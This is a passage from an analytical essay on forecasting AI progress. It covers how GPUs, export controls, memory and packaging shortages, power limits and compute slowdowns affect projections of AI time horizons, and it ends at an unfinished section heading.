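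The same thing could be happening to other ideas now. Capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chipmakers may now favor transformers so strongly that researchers neglect alternatives, such as diffusion models for text, that might be better in the long run. If so, past progress came partly from a match between one kind of algorithm and one kind of chip, and a forecaster can't assume the trend would continue with a new kind of algorithm or chip.

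But "lottery" understates the work of researchers, who looked for parallel hardware, tested it and rewrote their algorithms for it. The field was also changing for other reasons in the seven years between the 2005 paper on GPUs and AlexNet. Neural networks at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s, according to Sevilla and colleagues. By early 2012, the leading speech-recognition groups expected deep learning to bring major advances. AlexNet also needed ImageNet's million or so labeled training images, and its developers used dropout, a new technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from just memorizing its examples.

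*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers also influence hardware, because they can write algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available and so help create a market for them. This is truer today, when AI companies are the chipmakers' most important customers, than it was in 2005, when AI researchers had little buying power. With the GPU, researchers were lucky that someone else had paid for the chips, but it took years of deliberate effort to find out that the chips suited neural networks and to make them work.

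### Deep learning without video games

Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. But there is some evidence about how long deep learning would have taken without a market for video games, and therefore without cheap GPUs.

A rich company could already train very large networks without GPUs. In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Ranzato, Monga and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections in three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores (*Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*). A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues trained networks of similar size in a couple of days on three servers with four GPUs each (*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, 2013). (Hooker's version of this comparison has only four GPUs in total, which overstates the contrast.) Coates and colleagues thought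 Google's approach was probably beyond the means of most researchers. Without GPUs, deep learning might have started at a few large companies instead of in university laboratories.

A university could have tried to replace AlexNet's two cards with ordinary computers. By Raina and colleagues' measurements, it would have needed roughly 24 to 144 of them, not an impossible number. Writing the software would have been harder, because each training step depends on the one before, which makes it difficult to divide the work among many machines. The Google team got around this by letting machines update the network without waiting for one another, but few groups had the engineers to build such a system.

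Researchers could also have waited for CPUs to catch up. At the growth rate before 2010, a 12-fold to 72-fold gain would have taken 6 to 11 years. It might have taken longer, because CPU speeds had fallen behind their earlier trend after about 2005. But a company that believed in deep learning would not have waited that long, because it could have paid for a special chip, which takes two to three years by Hooker's figures. Without GPUs, though, companies might have needed more time to become convinced.

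The most plausible delay is perhaps three to six years, though it could have been more than ten if nobody had been willing to invest. This is a rough judgment, since every part of it depends on how people would have behaved in different circumstances. A delay of that size matters little for a forecast of "sometime this century", but it would make a forecast of a date five years away badly wrong.

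### The GPU on the three questions

The cause arose outside AI, at least at first. Sales to gamers funded the chips, and Nvidia offered CUDA to scientists and engineers of all kinds. AI later became a major source of demand for GPUs, so a model would be wrong to treat the growth of GPU computing in the 2020s as an outside event.

The change was not very abrupt. AlexNet surprised many people, but *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, from the research project AI Impacts, finds that it was only three to six years ahead of the earlier trend, depending on how one measures errors. It also notes that the earlier trend covered just two years, so the estimate is shaky. The growth rate of compute changed, but there was no visible jump in the amount. A change that looks smooth on a chart drawn a decade later can still take people by surprise when it happens, because hardly anyone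 was keeping such a chart at the time.

An extrapolation of Moore's law could not have included the switch to GPUs, because it has no variable for the type of chip. Brundage later asked for models that treat hardware as a separate variable. A forecaster with such a model in 2009 could have entered the speed-ups that Raina and colleagues had just published. The forecast would then have captured the one-time gain from the switch, but not the growth in spending that followed.

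The GPU was therefore a shock to simple trend forecasts, but a careful forecaster could have predicted part of it. It resembles a stock of unused hardware that researchers gradually learned to exploit. This case supports the claim that forecasting models leave out important hardware changes, but gives much weaker support to the claim that those changes are sudden. Recent export controls are a better test of the second claim.

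### How often technologies jump

One unusual case is weak evidence of how often to expect such changes. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, looked for abrupt jumps in 38 historical trends, including the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of Atlantic crossings. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. If a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then gains 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, which counts as a jump of 95 years.

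Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more. Twelve had a jump of more than 100 years that was also clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first transatlantic telegraph cable, caused these largest jumps. AI Impacts had picked trends it suspected of jumping, so the shares are closer to upper limits than to estimates for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* looked at 50 other technologies and found big jumps in 12. It gives a guess that about four of these would meet AI Impacts' strictest standard, and says that even four is probably too many.

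*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) estimates that the largest jumps occur at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. So if a ten-year forecast depends on four independent trends, there is about a 4% chance that at least one of them will have such a jump. Large jumps are rare, but they accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the 38 trends studied. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress at the previous rate.

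Some of the jumps were predictable. The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed didn't count for this record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Anyone who followed both speed and range could have expected a sudden jump once planes reached that distance. GPUs similarly improved for years before researchers had the tools to train neural networks on them.

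Sharp changes in the rate of growth may matter more for AI forecasts than jumps. Grace counted them in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a jump. After physicists discovered a new superconductor in 1987, for example, the record temperature for superconductivity began rising 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.4. Training compute around 2010 seems to be a rarer case, in which the rate changed sharply without a jump. Such a change can quickly make a forecast badly wrong. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, after five years it would be 1/32 of what the trend implied.

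## Shocks to AI chip supply since 2022

Since 2022, trade rules, shortages and a war have disrupted the supply of AI chips. These cases are a better test of the claim about hardware shocks than the GPU is, because they are recent, well measured and more abrupt.

### How an AI chip reaches a data center

A leading AI chip is several pieces of silicon joined in one package. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms, makes the logic, which does the calculations. It prints the circuits onto thin discs called wafers. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then mounts logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS.

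Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced logic production. TSMC makes a chip's logic roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. Cloud companies and AI developers then install the chips in data centers, which need grid connections and electrical transformers.

The scarcest component limits the number of finished chips, so doubling the output of logic adds none if memory is short. In 2025 the four leading US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that the designers could get more logic by outbidding phone makers, but more memory or packaging required new production lines. A forecast that only extends the trend in total compute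 does not account for this difference.

### Export controls

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Until then Nvidia had supplied about 90% of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The government has changed the rules many times since:

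- **October 2023:** The bureau tightened the controls in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Exporters could no longer send the chips to other countries for companies headquartered in China.
- **December 2024:** A new round of controls effectively closed the Chinese market for HBM.
- **April 2025:** The government blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. It reversed the decision three months later, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* recounts.
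- **January 2026:** The bureau began to consider sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 case by case. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps shipments to China at half the number sold in the United States and requires exporters to show that US customers won't have to wait.
- **November 2026:** The bureau extended the controls to rented compute. Exporters now need a license to supply a data center anywhere that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing power, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

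The last of these rules took effect three days after its release. Within days, TSMC halted orders for many advanced chips from Chinese customers without US licenses, as The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* reports. TSMC also reportedly held some shipments to designers outside China while it checked their compliance.

The size of the effect is much less clear. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, a falling share, but this excludes smuggled and rented chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for chips fell in China and rose in Southeast Asia, where data centers could rent them to Chinese companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000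 to 9 million H100-equivalents.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's AI compute, made by analysts who didn't share their numbers beforehand. One added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented compute and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and got 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, though the second method involved a lot of guessing.

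Export controls are largely an exogenous shock. Governments decided to impose and change them, but partly because AI was becoming more important, so the cause is not entirely outside AI. The changes came quickly. After 2022, a forecaster could have expected more changes but could hardly have predicted their dates, or whether the next one would tighten or loosen the rules. Forecasts of Chinese compute therefore need wider margins of error.

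The controls matter less for total world supply, because other buyers took many of the affected products. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of HBM to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, perhaps because those customers were stocking up. When that market closed, US chip designers bought the supply.

### The packaging limit

By then there was already a worldwide shortage of chip packaging, which lasted from late 2024 to early 2025. The four US chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output.

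TSMC was expanding its chip-packaging capacity very fast. According to Epoch AI, it could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 a year later, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. Capacity more than doubled in the year the shortage began, but demand grew even faster. The shortage eased as new lines opened in 2025. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) also describes some alternatives to TSMC's packaging. Nvidia turned to an outside contractor, Amkor, for some chips, while Google and Amazon began to adopt Intel's packaging method.

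This shortage limited growth, but it was not an exogenous shock. AI companies' own orders caused it, and a forecaster with data on chip-packaging lines could have predicted it.

### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became the scarcest component of AI chips in 2025. The four designers' share of the world's supply jumped in the first quarter, and in the second half of the year they took nearly all of it. They were making more chips and putting more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 141 on the older H200.

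The designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The rise is fairly clear, because the ranges that reflect uncertainty in memory costs alone, 48% to 56% and 60% to 67%, don't overlap.

Memory makers can't respond quickly. Chiam and colleagues calculate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes for phones and computers. They expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4, the next generation. New factories take at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and the makers have reason to be wary of overinvesting. TechInsights'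 *DRAM Super-Cycle?* puts the industry's stock at 31 weeks of memory during the glut of early 2023.

High prices don't necessarily direct more capacity to AI chips. By March 2026, ordinary memory had become so expensive that its profit margins were close to or above those on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which AI chips use. Chiam and colleagues concluded that AI companies would probably have to pay more for HBM to get memory makers to switch additional wafers to it.

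By autumn 2026, Samsung had sold all its 2027 HBM4 output, according to CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026). Samsung's third-quarter operating profit was 783% higher than a year earlier. According to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026), SK Hynix had long-term contracts for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity and planned to spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion won in 2025. Engadget cites a JP Morgan estimate that DRAM prices would reach five times their 2024 level by the end of 2026.

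Forecasts differ on how long the shortage will last. Samsung expects it to worsen in 2027 and continue into 2028, and SK Hynix thinks it could last through 2030, but experts quoted in one South Korean publication predicted a flood of new supply in 2029. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were at half their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. The memory makers know their factories best, but they also benefit when customers fear a long shortage and sign long contracts.

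Most of the memory shortage arose because AI demand grew faster than factories could expand, so a good model could have included it. Such a model would multiply the number of AI chips by the memory in each and compare the result with the output of factories already under construction. It would still need a forecast of demand for AI, and even suppliers got that wrong. TSMC receives chip orders long before the public sees the chips, yet its investment did not exceed its previous peak until 2025, and by March 2026 it was short of advanced logic too. The forecasters' error about memory is therefore understandable.

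### Power

Finished chips can't be used without electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centers' electricity use to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), a report on the agency's November outlook. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* gives data center capacity as 120 gigawatts today, with another 120 expected by the end of the decade, three quarters of it for AI.

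The IEA also tracked 93 data centers built specifically for AI. Their capacity grew tenfold in two years, to 17 gigawatts in September 2026, and should be about 50 gigawatts when they are complete. At the same growth rate, they would reach 50 gigawatts in about 11 months. To keep growing that fast, the industry would soon need many new sites, but *The IEA Weighs in* lists lead times of two to three years for transformers and five years for gas turbines. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centers already far exceed what the grids can support, and the IEA expects developers won't build all of them.

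Power limits can slow AI a great deal, but they are a poor example of a shock because they build up gradually, AI's own growth causes them, and forecasters can look up the lead times. The IEA has done this with some success. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) gives a central outlook for 2030 that is still close to the one from 2025, despite the boom in AI spending, because it accounts for bottlenecks in energy and chip supply.

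### Taiwan and the helium shock

A war, blockade or earthquake that stopped chip production in Taiwan would be a much clearer case. TSMC's 90% share of advanced logic slightly overstates Taiwan's share, because the company also has a factory in Arizona, but no other manufacturer could replace TSMC quickly. Judging by the production lags, deliveries of new AI chips would mostly end about eight weeks after packaging stopped.

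If the supply of new chips stopped, existing chips would keep running, so total compute would stop growing rather than collapse. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100 equivalents. If that stock would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold in a year, the rate in Epoch AI's November comparison, a year without new chips would leave it about 60% below trend.

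The risk grows with the length of the forecast. A 1% annual chance of such an interruption becomes about 10% over a decade, and a 3% annual chance becomes 26%. These probabilities are only illustrations, but they show why forecasters can nearly ignore Taiwan when predicting next year's compute but not when predicting compute in 2036.

Chipmakers faced a smaller outside shock in 2026, when Iranian strikes on a gas complex in Qatar removed about 30% of the world's helium supply within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers and the machines that print the finest circuits, and they have no practical substitute for it. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) found that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four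 years earlier.

Despite Qatar's helium shutdown, TSMC said in March that it expected no notable impact, and SK Hynix said it had enough stock and other suppliers (Tom's Hardware, *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*). By July the United States had become the main source of helium and other noble gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The cause was clearly exogenous and the loss of gas was large, but stocks and new suppliers seem to have made up for much of it before it affected AI chip supply. This is only mildly reassuring about a disruption to chip production in Taiwan, because a factory is harder to replace than a gas supplier.

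### New chip designs

Hardware can also improve abruptly, and a count of FLOP may miss the improvement. A language model first processes a whole question at once, which keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each token.

Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes and the chip reads 5 terabytes a second. The chip can then read the weights about 71 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 71 tokens a second with this method, no matter how many FLOP the chip can perform. When the chip serves many users together, each reading of the weights is shared among them, but the speed for each user still depends on how fast the chip reads memory.

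Groq, a chip company, builds the memory into the processor and uses no HBM. Its processor can move 150 terabytes of data a second, 30 times as much as the chip in the example. But built-in memory takes up a lot of space, so each processor holds little data and a large model needs many processors. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology. Cerebras takes a related approach and makes a single processor from an entire wafer.

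Data centers can also split the work of answering a question between two kinds of chip, one for reading the question and another for writing the answer. In September 2025 Nvidia presented the Rubin CPX, a chip for the first phase. By its 2026 developer conference, Nvidia had shelved the CPX and planned to ship Groq's type of processor for the second phase within the year, according to Tom's Hardware. A forecaster who relied on Nvidia's 2025 plans would have been modeling the wrong chip a few months later.

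Such changes can make a data center much more productive without increasing its peak FLOP. This may partly explain why capacity to run AI agents has recently grown faster than overall computing capacity. The January 2026 US export rule already sets separate limits for processing power and memory speed.

AI companies pay for most of this development, so its cause lies within AI. New designs are more of a measurement problem, because a model that tracks only FLOP will miss their gains or wrongly count them as algorithmic progress. These designs could matter a lot while memory is short, because chips with built-in memory avoid the HBM shortage altogether.

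### Why progress continued

The strongest evidence against the importance of these shocks is that leading models' scores rose at least as fast in 2026 as before, even though memory and advanced logic chips were scarce. If supply problems easily upset forecasts of AI capability, they should have done so that year.

One explanation is that memory makers and TSMC were producing more than ever for AI, though less than customers wanted. AI companies also took supplies from other buyers. Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer logic output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, mostly displacing chips for phones and ordinary computers. Diverting a quarter of the 2026 wafers meant for smartphones would yield about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were available. The largest companies have done best, with the five biggest cloud companies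 increasing their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

AI developers can temporarily increase their compute faster than the total supply grows by renting a larger share of it. When compute is short, they can also limit what they sell to protect research. Anthropic added $6 billion of annualized revenue in February 2026, and Chiam and colleagues believe it would have added more with more compute. Rental prices for Nvidia's Hopper chips were rising at the time, although the chips were almost two generations old. A forecast based on steadily falling compute prices would have been wrong about Hopper rental prices, even if it was right about capability.

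Better algorithms helped too, and METR did not attribute Anthropic's recent acceleration to faster growth in training compute. The shortage may also have slowed progress, but nobody can observe how fast models would have improved with more chips.

The objection is therefore good against the claim that supply shocks have already made forecasts of AI capability unreliable. It is less convincing about the next ten years, because AI companies can take supplies from other buyers only once. The four US designers already use nearly all HBM. If AI takes 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2027, taking the rest would increase AI's supply by only about a sixth. You expects that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, they could keep scaling only if the economy were transformed.

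## How a change in compute reaches AI capability

Once AI companies can no longer take chips from other buyers, a cut in supply will slow the growth of their installed stock of chips, leaving them with less compute than they would otherwise have had. This affects capability indirectly and after a delay. Companies choose which work to cut back, and their models are less capable only if training runs or experiments are smaller than planned.

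### Deliveries and installed chips

A hypothetical company has 100 units of compute and normally triples its stock every year, so it expects 200 new units in the first year. If a supply cut halves those deliveries, the stock doubles to 200 instead of tripling to 300. This puts the company about 4.4 months behind, because growing from 200 to 300 units at the normal rate takes ln(1.5)/ln(3) years.

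The long-run delay depends on what happens to deliveries after the first year:

| After the first year | Stock after 1, 2 and 3 years | Months behind after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| No shock at all | 300, 900, 2,700 | 0 |
| Deliveries return to the original schedule | 200, 800, 2,600 | 0.4 |
| The stock triples again each year | 200, 600, 1,800 | 4.4 |
| Deliveries stay at half the original schedule | 200, 500, 1,400 | 7.2 |
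| The stock only doubles each year | 200, 400, 800 | 13.3 |

A brief cut delays the company by a few months at most. Even if it also lost half of every later delivery, the delay would never exceed 7.6 months, because deliveries would still triple each year. In the last row the growth rate is lower, so the company falls another 4.4 months behind every year. A fire at a chip factory would probably resemble one of the first few cases, while a lasting limit on memory, power or money would resemble the last.

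In 2025 Epoch AI argued that compute growth would undergo this kind of lasting slowdown even without a shock. It estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using the result. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, building a large data center takes one to two years, and building a new leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see returns before they pay for the next step, so longer waits slow the growth of compute. OpenAI's compute was worth more than $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035. The estimate could be too pessimistic, since xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days.

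### From compute to time horizons

To turn a delay in compute into a delay in capability, a forecaster needs a formula that connects them. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker derive one for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. They assume that the horizon *Y* depends only on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

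*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

They also assume that researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, and that improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. For this they use a standard equation from the economics of growth:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E<sup>λ</sup>*

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, *E* is the compute used for experiments, and ∝ means "is proportional to". A higher *λ* means extra experiments help more, and a higher *β* means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. The equation has no term for researchers' work because Whitfill and colleagues assume that research is limited by compute rather than by people.

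The result follows in three steps. These use logarithmic growth rates, so doubling each year counts as half as fast as quadrupling each year.

1. More training compute and better algorithms both raise effective compute. The growth of *Y* is therefore *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*), where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
2. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *E<sup>λ</sup>*/*A<sup>β</sup>*. If algorithms improve too fast for the experiments to keep up, the bottom of this fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. It settles where both grow equally fast, so the growth of *A* is (*λ*/*β*) × the growth of *E*.
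3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate. The growth of *Y* is then *γ*(1 + *λ*/*β*) × the growth of compute.

If *γ* is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that *γ* is constant.

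They estimate *γ* at 0.454, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts *λ*/*β* at 0.95. Together these give a factor of 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months in METR's original study. If compute only doubles each year, the horizon doubles every 13.6 months.

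A slowdown in compute growth would take time to have its full effect. When experiments stop growing, researchers still have their existing chips and keep finding improvements, but at a gradually falling rate. In the formula, about half of the effect comes immediately through smaller training runs, and the rest comes later through slower progress in algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment takes months while compute is growing fast, and somewhat longer after a slowdown.

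### A test on two families of models

The formula implies that if algorithms stay the same, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include several sizes of model trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and also estimated horizons from other benchmarks.

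Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted one slope to all 30 data points. The slope accounted for 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened for the largest models, possibly because Meta had trained all its Llama models on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest one. They therefore used the Chinchilla scaling law to estimate how much compute a model with the best balance of size and training text would have needed to reach the same loss. This adjustment raised the R² to 0.949.

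The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, Llama and Qwen, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It also tests only the effect of training compute, not the effect of experiments on algorithms, which makes up nearly half of the factor of 0.885.

Algorithms could also improve less smoothly than the equation assumes. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes twice as much, and occasionally ten times as much. Six of the small improvements triple efficiency, and a company that runs many experiments can probably count on finding several a year. But one tenfold improvement equals about two years of normal progress in algorithms, and it could come in a year when compute hardly grew.

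Whitfill and colleagues also use their formula to estimate that algorithms have improved 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the threefold rate in other research, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

### What the model projected

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues took the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth from OpenAI's record, where the two had grown at nearly the same rate. They then applied it to OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In these plans, compute keeps growing at about the old rate until around 2028 and then slows. On the old trend, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time in 2029, but the slowdown delays this to 2033. For an 80% success rate on the same tasks, the delay is seven years.

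The delay is longer at 80% because an AI reaches that standard later, so more of the remaining progress happens at the slower rate. Suppose, for illustration, that growth drops to a quarter of its old rate in 2028. A milestone that would have come one year later now takes four years, a delay of three, and one that would have come two years later takes eight, a delay of six. A small error in estimating the old trend can therefore cause a large error in the forecast.

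Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which extra training compute helps less and less, as the flattening in their chart might suggest. This version fitted the Llama and Qwen data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. It gave a seven-year delay in reaching one-week tasks at 50% success, compared with two years in the main version.

### What has happened since

Time horizons have grown much faster than the model implied. According to Metavert, METR's data as of spring 2026 showed horizons doubling every 129 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) discusses METR's November update by Kinniment and colleagues. It cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

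On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. If horizons had doubled every seven months from then on, they would have reached a 40-hour work week in early 2028. Adding the model's two-year delay moves that date to around 2030, and the version with declining returns moves it to around 2035. Horizons actually reached 40 hours in 2026. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach a work month of 167 hours in mid-2027, about six years before the model's date.

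These comparisons are rough, because METR has changed its tasks and has trouble measuring the longest ones. In its January suite, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. But measurement error would have to be enormous to explain a gap of more than three years.

Faster growth in compute doesn't explain the gap either. With a factor of 0.885, research compute would have to grow ninefold a year to give a doubling time of 129 days, and almost fourteenfold to give one of 3.6 months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. Its November comparison put growth in total computing capacity at 2.6-fold, and that rate would give a doubling time of nearly ten months.

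One explanation for faster progress in AI capability is that developers changed what they used compute for. Epoch AI found that one trend for reasoning models and another for other models best fit three measures of capability. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not isolate the cause because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, spend more compute on each answer, and train models to write out their reasoning, all within a few months.

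The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argued early in 2026 that reinforcement learning could make the fast growth temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the compute budget, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. The post predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning had become a sizable part of spending and could no longer grow faster than the rest. METR's November figures don't show such a slowdown yet.

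None of this tests the main claim, which is about what happens when compute growth slows. Compute growth hasn't slowed at the leading companies, and the model did not project a slowdown before about 2028. Assuming one will come still looks reasonable, given the limits on memory and power. Halving compute growth could still halve the growth rate of time horizons, but from a faster starting rate. For example, a horizon that would otherwise double every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months.

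The projected dates are much less useful now. At the current pace, AI would be able to do one-month tasks before the slowdown starts, so the projected four-year delay would disappear. The formula may be right about slowdowns, but forecasters who use it also need to know how fast AI will improve before the slowdown begins.

### Inputs that grew together

Past data can't show how much a compute slowdown would matter, because the inputs to AI grew together. According to Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's staff grew about 1.6-fold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon 3.4-fold, the horizon is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.885, and also to the number of staff raised to the power 2.6. A forecaster could also leave out both inputs and say that the horizon grows 3.4-fold every year for unknown reasons.

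All three descriptions fit such a history perfectly, but they imply different forecasts if compute growth halves while hiring continues. The horizon would then take 13.6 months to double if it depends on compute, but still 6.8 months if it depends only on staff or the date.

The Llama and Qwen developers varied compute while keeping their methods nearly the same. Comparing their models makes it very unlikely that training compute has no effect on capability. The comparison doesn't help to determine how much experiments contributed to better algorithms and how much the people who design them did.

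The inputs stopped moving together at Anthropic in 2026. When Claude Mythos came out that spring, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the apparent acceleration might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR later investigated and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's roughly doubled pace, The Indian Express reports.

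This is fairly strong evidence against a fixed ratio between compute growth and capability growth. It isn't evidence that compute has stopped mattering, since training compute did not shrink at Anthropic. To find out whether it still matters, forecasters would need to compare companies whose compute grew at different rates, but most leading companies don't publish those figures.

### Research labor, human and artificial

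Whitfill and colleagues also tried adding human researchers to their model. They replaced experimental compute with a combination of researchers (weighted 0.67) and experiments (weighted 0.33). Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because training compute has its own direct effect and the number of researchers grows much more slowly than compute. If compute stopped growing and hiring continued at the old rate, the time horizon would double only about every five years.

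AI that does research is a more serious objection, because AI labor can grow much faster than a company can hire. The original model assumes this won't happen. Whitfill and colleagues say the model applies only until a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware. In their version with staff, if compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, total research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep the horizon growing at the same speed.

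The answer depends heavily on the weights. As a rough check on them, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If both losses would hurt research equally, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and staff 0.41. With those weights, research labor would have to grow about 25-fold a year to make up for the slowdown. Hypothetical three-month trade-offs are a weak basis for that number, but they suggest that compute may be harder to replace than the original weights imply.

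The formula may also overstate how far labor can substitute for experiments. It sets no limit, but at some point additional researchers, human or artificial, would just be waiting for results. METR found no such limit at Anthropic, but this is weak evidence against one because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

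AI agents that do research also need chips to run. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 worth. A shortage of compute would therefore limit AI labor as well as experiments. Agents can reduce the number of experiments needed for each discovery, but using them makes the companies more dependent on hardware for research labor.

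### Cheaper chips also depend on spending

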